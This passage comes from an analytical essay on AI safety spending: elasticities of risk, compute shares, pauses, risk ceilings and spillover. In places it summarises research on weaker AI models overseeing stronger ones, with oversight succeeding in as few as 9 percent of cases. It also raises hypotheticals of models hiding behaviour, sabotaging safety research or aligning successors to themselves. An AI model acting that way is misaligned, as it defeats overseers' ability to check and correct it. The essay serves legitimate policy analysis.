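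A larger gap in the evidence is the effect of changing the safety share, because the pause judgement concerns only what a laboratory learns in a year at its usual share. Gan fills this gap by assuming that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. The elasticity would be 0.07 if nine-tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, and 1.3 if all of it did and the returns didn't diminish. Both values fit the 75 and 40 percent figures exactly as well as Gan's own. Gan warns that matching the target doesn't validate the assumed returns to safety compute.

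Fudenberg and Koh study how firms behave for any speed of safety progress and any jump in hazard. This suits their purpose, but they don't estimate their threshold, so a planner gets no number to use.

### Where a single elasticity breaks down

Any estimate of how strongly risk responds to safety spending has to come from something other than counting catastrophes, because no AI catastrophe has happened and an existential one could happen only once. To test whether doubling the safety budget lowers a risk of 1 percent a decade to 0.5 percent, we would need to observe about 4,700 separate decades at each level of spending, by the usual statistical standards.

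An elasticity also describes the effect of small changes, while most proposals would multiply safety spending several times over. In Jones's baseline, the elasticity is 0.03 when spending is 1 percent of GDP. If it stayed constant, a tenfold increase in spending would remove 7 percent of the risk, but in the model the increase removes 22 percent. If risk falls sharply at some threshold of spending, a prediction that assumes a constant elasticity could be completely wrong, in either direction.

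Some safety work is limited more by time than by compute. Gan's paper on risk ceilings considers a hazard limit of about 4.9 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model at the end of the takeoff period would have a hazard about 57 times that limit, so research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. This takes 47 months at the usual 5 percent of the laboratory's compute. Using all of it shortens the time only to about 17 months, because twenty times as much compute makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, then even with all the compute it would take longer than the 30 months that the regulator in the paper can wait.

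In Gan's model of compute, the elasticity at the usual share is proportional to how long researchers have before the danger arrives. The hazard comes after nearly 16 months on average, which gives an elasticity of 0.34. If it came after 8 months and nothing else changed, the elasticity would be 0.17. An elasticity taken from a long research programme would therefore be too high for a crash programme.

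Research may become more or less productive as models improve. Stronger models could help with the work or be better subjects for it, but methods developed on weak models could stop working on strong ones. Gan runs the same model under several assumptions about this effect, keeping the underlying danger the same. The last column below gives each run's implied average elasticity of the cumulative hazard.

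| Assumption about safety research | Risk with 5 percent of compute | Risk with 14.5 percent | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75 percent | 58 percent | 0.44 |
| A quarter as productive | 98 percent | 97 percent | 0.12 |
| Half as productive | 94 percent | 88 percent | 0.23 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51 percent | 31 percent | 0.63 |
| Early knowledge loses half its protection by the end | 87 percent | 77 percent | 0.32 |
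| Productivity triples, with the same total learning at the usual share | 78 percent | 62 percent | 0.41 |
| Learning grows with the amount of compute as well as the share | 59 percent | 35 percent | 0.68 |

The elasticity drops by about a quarter when early knowledge loses half its value, but it hardly changes when the laboratory learns the same amount but learns more of it late. In the run at a quarter of the productivity, nearly tripling the safety share cuts the hazard by 11 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point because the hazard is so high to begin with.

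Finally, research may be unable to reduce some of the risk. A developer may ignore what researchers find, or someone may misuse a model that follows instructions perfectly. In Jones's function, this limits the elasticity to at most 0.085 at any level of spending if research can remove a fifth of the risk, 0.28 if it can remove half, and 0.72 if it can remove four-fifths.

The functions of Aschenbrenner and Gan leave out risk that spending cannot remove, so they probably overstate how much high spending helps. Suppose that in the worked example half of a 1 percent risk is irremovable and Gan's function applies to the other half. The best share of GDP to spend falls only from about 2 to 1.4 percent, but the remaining risk rises from 0.1 to nearly 0.6 percent. A planner who ignores irremovable risk may therefore choose roughly the right budget but be far too confident about the result. If the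 irremovable risk is very large, slower or smaller deployment is more useful than research funding, provided it would reduce the danger directly.

### What experiments and forecasts can measure

Researchers can measure how well a safety technique works, even though they can't run experiments on catastrophe. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied games where a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one or tries to catch it misbehaving. They measured how performance changes with the models' general ability, then estimated how often a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, would keep control.

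They measure ability in Elo points, the scale used for chess players, on which a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games out of eleven. When the system was 400 points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeded in an estimated 52 percent of cases in a debate game, about 14 percent in a game of social deception, 10 percent in finding a flaw planted in code, and 9 percent in a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

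This is evidence that a given method protects less well as models grow more capable, as in Gan's run where early knowledge loses value. It also suggests that the loss of protection varies greatly between tasks. But the study varies the gap in ability, so it doesn't show a planner what happens when the budget changes. We also don't know how failure in a game relates to the probability of catastrophe.

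Forecasters could estimate the elasticity more directly by giving the risk at two different safety budgets. A drop from 5 to 4 percent when the budget doubles, for instance, would imply an elasticity of 0.32. Most of the forecasts described earlier include the effect of whatever safety work the forecaster expects, so they don't show how much that work reduces the risk. The AI Futures Project's figures of 75 and 40 percent are closer to what a planner needs, because they compare two policies. However, the policies differ in much more than spending, and the figures are the group's own illustration.

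Surveys of this kind would collect opinions about an elasticity that nobody has observed, but they could still be useful. The planner's problem would be much easier if informed people's answers ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 than if they ranged from 0.01 to 1.

According to Gan, a proper test of the compute model would require, among other things, the rate at which particular kinds of safety work reduce the hazard that assessors report. Paper counts and safety test scores wouldn't be enough, since neither can be converted into an amount of hazard.

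### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and ordinary research

Commercial aviation shows that sustained effort can make a dangerous technology very safe. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell 39-fold in a little under fifty years, halving about every nine years.

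In Gan's baseline, safety research halves the hazard every eight months, more than thirteen times aviation's pace. Over an 18-month takeoff period, this would lower the hazard by 79 percent, compared with about 11 percent at the slower rate.

The comparison with aviation may understate how much AI safety spending can achieve, because AI systems may do much of the research themselves and because airlines had already made the easiest improvements by 1968, when flying was fairly safe. But aviation engineers could investigate every crash, and each new generation of aircraft obeyed the same physics as the last. AI researchers have neither advantage. We also can't estimate the elasticity for aviation from its safety record, because better engines, radar, training and regulation all arrived together and nobody knows how much each dollar contributed. I would still take the record as a reason to treat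 Gan's productivity figure as optimistic, at least until someone shows that AI safety research moves unusually fast.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that its worst accidents are rare. Power reactors have run for some 20,000 reactor-years, with three accidents that everyone counts as severe: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If such accidents occur at random, three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 reactor-years, a fourteenfold range. Estimating how the rate responded to safety spending would mean splitting those three accidents between periods of high and low spending, leaving too few in each for a useful comparison.

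Nuclear engineers deal with this by studying smaller failures. They measure how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then calculate how likely those failures are to combine into a meltdown. The method works best when engineers know how a plant can fail and the parts fail often enough to measure. AI developers know far less about how their systems can fail, and the small failures they measure could also be misleading if a model hides its behaviour.

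Aschenbrenner cites work by Bloom and colleagues that found sharply diminishing returns to research in a wide range of industries. He assumes the same returns for safety research because he sees no reason to expect different ones. That is a sensible starting point for a mature field, but AI safety is young and small. Its early returns could be higher than those of an established industry, or close to zero if safety research has little effect until spending reaches some threshold.

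The nuclear method suggests measurements that laboratories could start making now. Anthropic has already reported how often its monitoring system blocks its AI agents' decisions. If laboratories published such rates alongside their safety budgets, and tested how the rates changed when a team got more compute or time, outsiders could estimate an elasticity for small failures. Estimating the elasticity for catastrophes would also require a model of how small failures combine into large ones.

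## Choosing a share before anyone knows how productive safety research is

A society can commit to rules for AI before it knows how much danger a month of safety research removes, but either the level of risk or the timing of new capabilities will be uncertain. If it fixes how laboratories divide their compute, regulators know roughly when new capabilities will arrive but not how dangerous they will be. If it caps monthly risk, laboratories have to slow down until they can meet the cap, and the length of the delay is uncertain.

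Gan's paper on risk ceilings compares the two approaches, using the same laboratory and 18-month takeoff period as before. The fixed rule gives safety 25 percent of compute, capability research 7.7 percent and customers the rest. The ceiling limits the combined hazard of three leading companies to 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each. Both rules delay capabilities by at most 12 months if safety research is as productive as in Gan's baseline. The table shows the results if safety research is less productive, with the underlying danger adjusted so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

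| Productivity, relative to the baseline | Delay with fixed shares | Risk with fixed shares | Delay with the ceiling | Risk with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 12 months | 16 percent | 12 months | 65 percent |
| Half | 12 months | 40 percent | 25 months | 82 percent |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60 percent | 52 months | 95 percent |

The ceiling does badly because it limits the danger in each month but not the total. A laboratory that spends 30 months at 4.9 percent a month runs a total risk of 77 percent without exceeding the ceiling. When safety research is unproductive, the laboratory stays near the limit for years. In this version of the ceiling, the laboratory also moves chips into safety research only once it reaches the limit, whereas under the fixed rule it starts on the first day. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against starting late than against ceilings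 in general.

A fixed share can also raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, this fixed rule raises it by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. A safety share taken only from customers can't raise the risk, because it leaves development on schedule. At worst, the chips are wasted. Doubt about how productive safety research will be is therefore a reason to take the first extra safety compute from customers.

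### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

A government worried about rivals would want to limit the delay as well as the risk. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both to keep to the 4.9 percent ceiling and to delay no capability by more than 12 months.

To meet this ceiling, research has to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, as calculated earlier. That takes 5.8 halvings at 2.9 months each, or 17.2 months, even if all compute goes to safety research. The laboratory has at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If research is *a* times as productive as in the baseline, the minimum becomes 17.2/*a* months, which fits within 30 only if *a* is at least 0.57.

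With twelve months of permitted delay, the minimum productivity is 0.57 times the baseline value, so a regulator who can't rule out a productivity of half the baseline can't guarantee both promises under any rule. With six months, the minimum would be 0.72. The 0.57 minimum doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, provided the ceiling changes in proportion. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the matching ceiling would be about 1 percent a month and the minimum would still be 0.57.

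### Doing the safety research first

The 17.2-month bound is calculated as if every chip did safety research throughout, which would leave none to build the final model. Gan finds a workable policy that comes close to the bound, in which the laboratory does safety research first and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed.

For the first 12 months, all compute goes to safety research and capabilities stand still. The laboratory's compute meanwhile quadruples. When development resumes, the laboratory needs only an eighth of its compute to match the research effort that originally took half of it. This stays true at every later stage, because

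x₀ · e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x₀ · K(u).

Here K is total compute, G its growth rate, x₀ the usual 50 percent research share, τ the length of the wait, and u the time since development began. Every capability arrives exactly a year late, and the remaining seven-eighths of compute can go to safety research during development too.

Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the baseline. It is not known whether any policy could keep both if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69. Most of the gap comes from transition risk. Advancing at full pace doubles the hazard at each level, so the laboratory needs one more halving than the simple bound includes.

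If safety research has the lower productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent at full speed. If research is as productive as in the baseline, the policy leaves a 2 percent risk, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

Customers would lose 13 percent of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. The percentage is this small only because computing power grows so much in the later years. Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and their total loss would be about four times what they would receive during an entire takeoff at full speed. The largest sacrifice in Gan's model of compute allocation was 2.2 percent over five years. The 13 percent figure is based on customers returning to 45 percent of compute once development ends. If they could instead use all the chips that development frees, they would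 lose about five and a half times the services of the takeoff period.

I doubt a company could carry out this plan alone. It needs compute to quadruple during a year without paying customers, and the model assumes that growth without including a source of funding. A government could cover the cost, or a laboratory could use a milder version. If evidence ruled out productivity below the baseline value, the version of the policy that gives up the fewest services would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start. Development would then take 21 percent of compute, safety 40 percent and customers 39 percent. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, and the risk would be 8 percent.

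Better evidence about safety research would thus let customers keep about 9 percent of five-year services that they would otherwise lose, with the same ceiling and deadline. The regulator also needs to know whether early research still protects against later models. If it loses half of its protective effect by the end of the takeoff period, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07, and the policy would break the ceiling even at the baseline productivity.

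### How much a fixed share loses through ignorance

A regulator who makes no promise about risk can use a weaker test, which measures how much worse a fixed share does than the share an informed regulator would have chosen. Gan's allocation paper applies this test to 13 versions of safety research. They include the earlier variations in productivity and in the lasting value of early knowledge, as well as cases where danger continues after the takeoff period. Some versions have capability spillover, in which a chip used for safety research advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a chip used for capability research.

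The regulator picks one constant division of compute that stays within the cap on lost services and meets the 12-month deadline in all 13 versions. The division's regret in each version is its risk minus the lowest risk the regulator could have achieved with a constant division if it had known which version was true. Gan searches 11,804 divisions for the one whose largest regret is smallest. This method, called minimax regret, doesn't require anyone to say how likely each version is.

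| Cap on lost services | Can customers use freed chips? | Chosen safety share | Largest regret without spillover | Largest regret with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | Yes | 14.5 percent | 0 points | 5.9 points |
| 11.5 percent | No | 14 percent | 0.15 points | 4.9 points |
| 34.5 percent | Yes | 30.5 percent | 0.28 points | 6.5 points |
| 34.5 percent | No | 27 percent | 0.1 points | 7.4 points |
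| 69.1 percent | Yes | 41.5 percent | 0.17 points | 7.8 points |
| 69.1 percent | No | 41 percent | 0.17 points | 8.4 points |

Without spillover, a given division of compute leads to the same development dates and loss of services however well safety research works. The regulator therefore knows in advance which divisions are acceptable, and the best of them is nearly the same in every version. With spillover, extra safety compute also speeds up development, so customers lose less than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would have used that slack to devote more compute to safety.

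In the first row of the table, learning whether there is spillover would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. Spillover is probably also easier to measure, since a laboratory can check whether a safety method makes its models more capable without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

A share with low regret can still leave a high risk. In the earlier runs, the 14.5 percent share left a risk of 97 percent when research was a quarter as productive as in the baseline. The test also takes the cap on lost services as given, so it shows how to use a sacrifice of that size but not how large the sacrifice should be.

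If the share is modest, answering even that question may not require a good estimate of productivity. Even at that low productivity, the larger share lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points. At the earlier example's values for lives and services, this reduction is worth about $40 trillion to Americans, while customers give up about $175 billion. The estimate matters more for a regulator considering a slowdown in development, because delay adds risk if the research done in the meantime is useless.

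### Changing the rule as evidence arrives

Gan's regulator chooses a rule once and never revises it. Other economists have studied how fast to introduce a technology when its dangers become clearer over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that could raise productivity growth in many sectors but might also be misused. They find that society should adopt it gradually, usually starting slowly and then speeding up.

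If the possible damage from a technology is large and proportional to its productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A technology that improves quickly does more harm if it turns out to be dangerous, so learning this before adopting it is more valuable. Acemoglu and Lensman add that firms adopt inefficiently when they don't bear all of the damage.

In that model, society learns by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning by doing, since some dangers show up only when people develop or use a technology on a larger scale. Learning by doing is risky because scaling up can't be undone, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. In their model, a firm knows at least as much about the technology as its regulator does, but it weighs harm less or gains more than society does.

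Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator raises the cap as evidence arrives, and the firm may go slower without penalty. They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however strongly it favours risk.

The firm's private knowledge does no harm under such a limit. Suppose another step brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 10 if it isn't, while the firm counts the loss as only 5. Society should take the step if the chance of danger is below 9 percent, and the firm will take it if the chance is below 17 percent. If the firm holds back because it has learned that the chance is 20 percent, society is also better off. The regulator therefore has to restrain the firm when it wants to go too fast, but never has to push it forward.

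The speed limit also suits governments that can't bind their successors. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with this best guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never later want to replace. Gan's year of safety research lacks such a proof. If research looked weak after six months, a regulator might be tempted to give up or to extend the pause past the deadline.

But a speed limit doesn't determine what share of compute should go to safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to let a dangerous technology become safe while society waits, as it might if safety research succeeds, and the speed limit remains the best rule. However, spending doesn't affect how fast the technology becomes safe, so the model can't be used to choose how much safety research to do. A regulator could combine the two approaches by starting with a modest safety share and a cap on capability research,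 then adjusting both as evidence came in. The AI Futures Project's proposal follows this pattern, starting the safety minimum at 5 percent and raising it later.

### Spending now or saving for later

A philanthropist can save money and earn interest on it, but a laboratory can't save unused chip time for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), a study from the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how quickly a single funder should spend an endowment of about $4 billion set aside for AI risk.

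The funder buys research and influence over AI developers. Both make the world better prepared, with diminishing returns to spending in any one year. As preparation increases, the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive and chooses the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success.

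Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimate that actual spending at the time was no more than 3 percent.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 percent | 18 percent | 15 percent |
| Medium | 30 percent | 12 percent | 10 percent |
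| Hard | 35 percent | 8 percent | 5 percent |

These figures are approximate yearly averages up to 2030, as shares of the funder's capital, so they can't be compared directly with shares of compute or GDP. The pattern is more useful than the levels, because the inputs, including the returns to research, are the researchers' guesses.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, because saved money would come too late, but for more saving if AGI is decades away, so that the funder can later afford to reach the steep part of the curve. This resembles the earlier threshold case, in which a budget that is too small achieves almost nothing. With a tenth of the endowment, the funder saves more at first, and the discounted chance of success falls from 32 to 9 percent. With ten times the endowment, the funder spends much faster and the chance rises to 67 percent.

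Even someone who expects AGI soon may do best to save in case it comes late, though Cook and Corlouer find this only occasionally. It requires a low chance of success now, large gains from a level of preparation reachable within a few decades, a low discount rate, and influence that either stays affordable or matters little.

They also consider a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder spends some of the remaining money quickly. Being able to spend 10 percent of the money in the last six months raises the value of the best plan by 36 percent. The best schedule also has higher spending before the alarm, even though the funder could hold back money for it.

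### What acting early means

Early action is mostly the better choice in these models, but the kind of action differs. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is adopting the technology slowly at first, which needs no research budget. In Cook and Corlouer's, it is spending money sooner. Gan's regulator does both, by holding back capabilities while safety research has all the compute.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are the least committed to early restraint. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. This fits Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. If stronger models are the best source of evidence about danger, pausing too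 soon wastes time that would be more useful later.

Gan tests how much this objection matters for a single 12-month pause in which safety gets the compute normally used for capability research. In the baseline, the best time to pause is at the very start, and the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start is a little after month 9, and the risk falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the pause comes at the very start.

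If the baseline holds and the regulator waits until month 9 to pause, Gan's equations give a risk of about 24 percent instead of 15. Pausing too late therefore adds about 9 percentage points to the risk, compared with 3 for pausing too early, so a regulator who can't tell the two cases apart should lean towards the early pause.

This advice applies to a pause early in Gan's takeoff period, when AI can already write all of a laboratory's code. It doesn't imply that a pause years earlier would have helped. It also assumes that the danger ends when development does. Gan finds that a delay late in development becomes more valuable if the danger continues, because knowledge gained near the end then keeps protecting people afterward.

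## Whether more compute is what safety research needs

In Gan's model, a laboratory turns chips into safety knowledge by a fixed rule. Actual research also needs researchers, and safety research may need more people per chip than capability research does. If so, safety will receive a larger share of the money than of the compute.

Suppose a laboratory gives safety 20 percent of its research money, and compute makes up 30 percent of the cost of safety research and 70 percent of the cost of capability research. Out of every $100, safety gets $20 and spends $6 of it on compute. Capability research gets $80 and spends $56 on compute. Safety's share of research compute is then 6/62, or about 10 percent. In general, if m is safety's share of the money, and a and b are the fractions that safety and capability research spend on compute, safety's share of the compute is

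m·a / (m·a + (1 − m)·b).

| Safety's share of research money | Share of research compute | Share of spending on people and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 37 percent |
| 33 percent | 18 percent | 54 percent |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent |

At these costs, a laboratory that followed Bengio's proposal could give safety a third of its budget and more than half of its staff, but only 18 percent of its research compute.

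The 70 percent is realistic. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, research compute made up 75 percent of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and 72 percent of Z.ai's. Compute's share of research spending is probably a little higher, since some of the staff do other work.

The guess that compute makes up 30 percent of safety's costs is probably too low for a leading laboratory in 2026. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If 60 percent of that goes to research, as in 2025, and 6 percent of the research compute goes to safety, then safety uses about $1.4 billion of compute a year. For that to be only 30 percent of safety's costs, Anthropic would have to spend another $3.4 billion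 a year on safety staff and overheads, which is more than it spent on everything other than compute in 2025.

If compute were instead 75 percent of the cost of safety research and 90 percent of the cost of capability research, safety research would get 17 percent of the compute with 20 percent of the money. Its shares of money and compute get closer as compute becomes most of the cost of both kinds of research.

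### How much money the field could absorb

One percent of American GDP, about $290 billion, is seven times what Anthropic spends on compute in a year and about 200 times its estimated spending on safety compute. Safety groups outside the laboratories have far less to spend. Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that funders were spending no more than 3 percent a year of about $4 billion, or at most $120 million.

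Suppose the whole field, laboratories included, now spends $5 billion a year. That would reach $290 billion in nearly six years if it doubled every year, or in about three if it quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has. Over an 18-month takeoff like Gan's, even fourfold yearly growth would bring it only to $40 billion, or 0.14 percent of GDP.

It is harder to scale up the number of researchers than the amount of compute. If compute took 30 percent of a $290 billion budget, the remaining $203 billion would cover staff and overheads for about 200,000 researchers at $1 million each. The field has far fewer researchers than that, and new ones need experienced ones to train them. When funding grows faster than the number of researchers, it mostly raises salaries, though the money isn't entirely wasted if higher pay draws researchers away from capability work.

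Chips are easier to buy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so a safety programme could rent a great deal without taking any from the leading laboratories. But those laboratories may use a much larger share within a few years, and the programme would then have to take compute from them or wait for new chips. Spending the whole $290 billion on chips would also take nearly a third of what the world now invests in AI chips and data centres each year.

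One percent of GDP is therefore more plausible as a target to reach over Jones's ten years than as next year's budget. A planner with only a year or two would run out of useful ways to spend the money well before reaching the shares Jones calculates. Slowing capability research might then be better, since it doesn't require a new workforce.

### Work that needs little compute and work that needs a lot

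According to IT之家, Anthropic calls its 6 percent figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers. Anthropic adds the caveat that safety research often needs far less compute than frontier training. This is true of work such as developing a theory or testing a method on a small model.

Other safety work needs a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project distinguishes research that needs large experiments ahead of time from safeguards that use compute while a model is running, such as better monitoring. The compute needed for monitoring grows with use. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, classifiers that monitor for misuse take 4 percent of all compute when customers use 19 percent, and 11 percent when pacing raises the customers' share to 51 percent. In both cases, the classifiers need about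 a fifth as much compute as customers use.

Testing can also require a lot of compute. Standard tests limit how much compute an AI agent may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit changes how capable an agent appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the frontier seems to be moving. Earlier results on hacking tasks suggested that tests with modest limits understate what models can do. A laboratory that tests a model with too little compute could therefore miss a dangerous ability and judge the model safe.

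### Substituting chips for researchers

How much a safety team gains from extra chips depends on how well chips can make up for a shortage of people. Most of the evidence on this comes from capability research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45.

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. Researchers come up with ideas and write code, and compute runs the tests. Tripling compute alone speeds up progress by 64 percent, tripling labour alone speeds it up by 83 percent, and tripling both triples the speed.

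If safety research followed Greenblatt's equation for capability research, Gan's constant rule, which roughly triples safety compute, would speed up learning by about 63 percent without any new staff. In Gan's model the gain is 36 percent, so Gan assumes that compute matters less to safety research than Greenblatt assumes it does to capability research.

The equation can also show whether a team is short of chips. A team gets the most progress for its money when it spends 45 percent of its budget on compute, the same as compute's exponent. If safety research spends 30 percent on compute, another dollar of compute adds 1.9 times as much progress as another dollar spent on people. If it spends 75 percent, another dollar spent on people adds 3.7 times as much as another dollar of compute. On the rough figures for Anthropic, its safety research could well be short of people rather than chips.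 But compute may still be the best purchase if the laboratory can't find good researchers at the going rate.

Chips and people may also be worse substitutes for each other than in Greenblatt's equation, where the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one input replaces another) is 1. If it were 0.5, and both inputs mattered equally at the start, unlimited compute could at most double the pace of research with a fixed staff, and unlimited labour could at most double it with a fixed stock of chips.

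METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

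Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must have become. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, research labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present increase in research labour at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

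If the elasticity were as low as 0.5, labour alone could at most double the pace, so it could hardly have produced that acceleration. Either compute and labour substitute for each other more easily than that, or Anthropic also increased its compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add compute once AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's equation, if labour and compute rise by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

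Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Once AI can do research, a laboratory can use chips for labour as well as experiments, by running more copies of a model. OpenAI planned to use the compute it pledged in 2023 this way. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

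Safety seems to be a larger part of this AI-driven research than of research in general. In IT之家's account of Anthropic's July figures, safety used 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, twice its 6 percent share for all research.

In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, so a fully automated safety team with twice the chips would work twice as fast. Parrack (2026) is more cautious in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, because many researchers working in parallel get less done than their number suggests. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research 1.9 times as fast. This speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio, which implies that tripling compute speeds up research by about 75 percent. If safety research responded the same way, the gain would be twice what Gan assumes, and a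 larger safety share would remove more risk than Gan's results suggest.

If safety research does need less compute than capability research, it could gain more from automation. A tenfold increase in labour makes research 3.5 times as fast when labour's exponent is 0.55, and five times as fast when it is 0.7.

Safety research may not speed up this much. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Nobody has an answer key for whether a model is hiding its goals. A misaligned model might also sabotage the work. The AI Futures Project would delay using new models in AI research, partly because it worries that a misaligned one could align its successor to itself instead of to its developers.

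Somebody therefore has to check the research that AI models produce. If people must do a tenth of the work themselves, total labour can rise at most tenfold, however many copies of the model a laboratory runs. Older models that the laboratory trusts more can do some of the checking, but they need compute too.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Training from human feedback is the best-known case of capability spillover. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly as a safety technique, because it is hard to write down exactly what an AI should do. People pick the better of two outputs from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly.

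In 2022 OpenAI applied this method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Applying the method to the full-sized model took less than 2 percent of the compute used in its original training. ChatGPT, released that November, relied on the same method, and its success brought in money for much larger models.

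The method did improve safety, since developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. It also made the models' existing abilities easier to use, which made the models far more valuable to customers. Someone sorting OpenAI's compute into safety and capability research would have had no good way to classify this work.

Nearly every model of the safety share assumes that compute can be divided between safety and capabilities. Suppose a laboratory devotes 6 percent of its research compute to work that only improves safety, 84 percent to work that only improves capabilities, and 10 percent to work that does both. Safety's share is 6 percent without the mixed work and 16 percent with it. If the mixed work also counts fully towards capabilities, the two shares add up to 110 percent.

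Gan's runs with spillover and the AI Futures Project's projections keep the categories separate, and both assume that safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as capability research does. Under that assumption, moving ten percentage points of compute from customers to safety speeds up capabilities as much as adding two points to capability research would, and taking the ten points from capability research instead slows capabilities only as much as an eight-point cut would.

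A spillover ratio of a fifth may be reasonable as an average, but nobody has measured it, and the ratio for a single project can be far higher. For training from human feedback, it was probably well over one. Spillover also accounts for most of the regret from committing early to a fixed share in Gan's comparison, so it would be worth measuring.

Some investors see the overlap as good news. *Turning compute into intelligence*, from Air Street Press, includes the heading "Safety is a capability, not a tax on it". If that were generally true, companies would fund plenty of safety research for their own profit, and a required share would matter less. But they would still have little reason to pay for work that makes catastrophe less likely without improving the product, so a required share would have to protect that work.

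### Checking a laboratory's figures

A required share is of little use unless somebody can check it. Under the AI Futures Project's publication requirement, auditors would see the full records of all work on a company's safety compute, but wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety. Researchers could ask them for permission to withhold specific details, but the auditors would make sure any progress on capabilities was made public.

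The group considers one alternative competitive with the publication requirement. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its best models. The government would then adjust the minimum share based on that estimate. Companies could keep sensitive work private, but auditors would have to make the judgement about capabilities that publication is meant to avoid.

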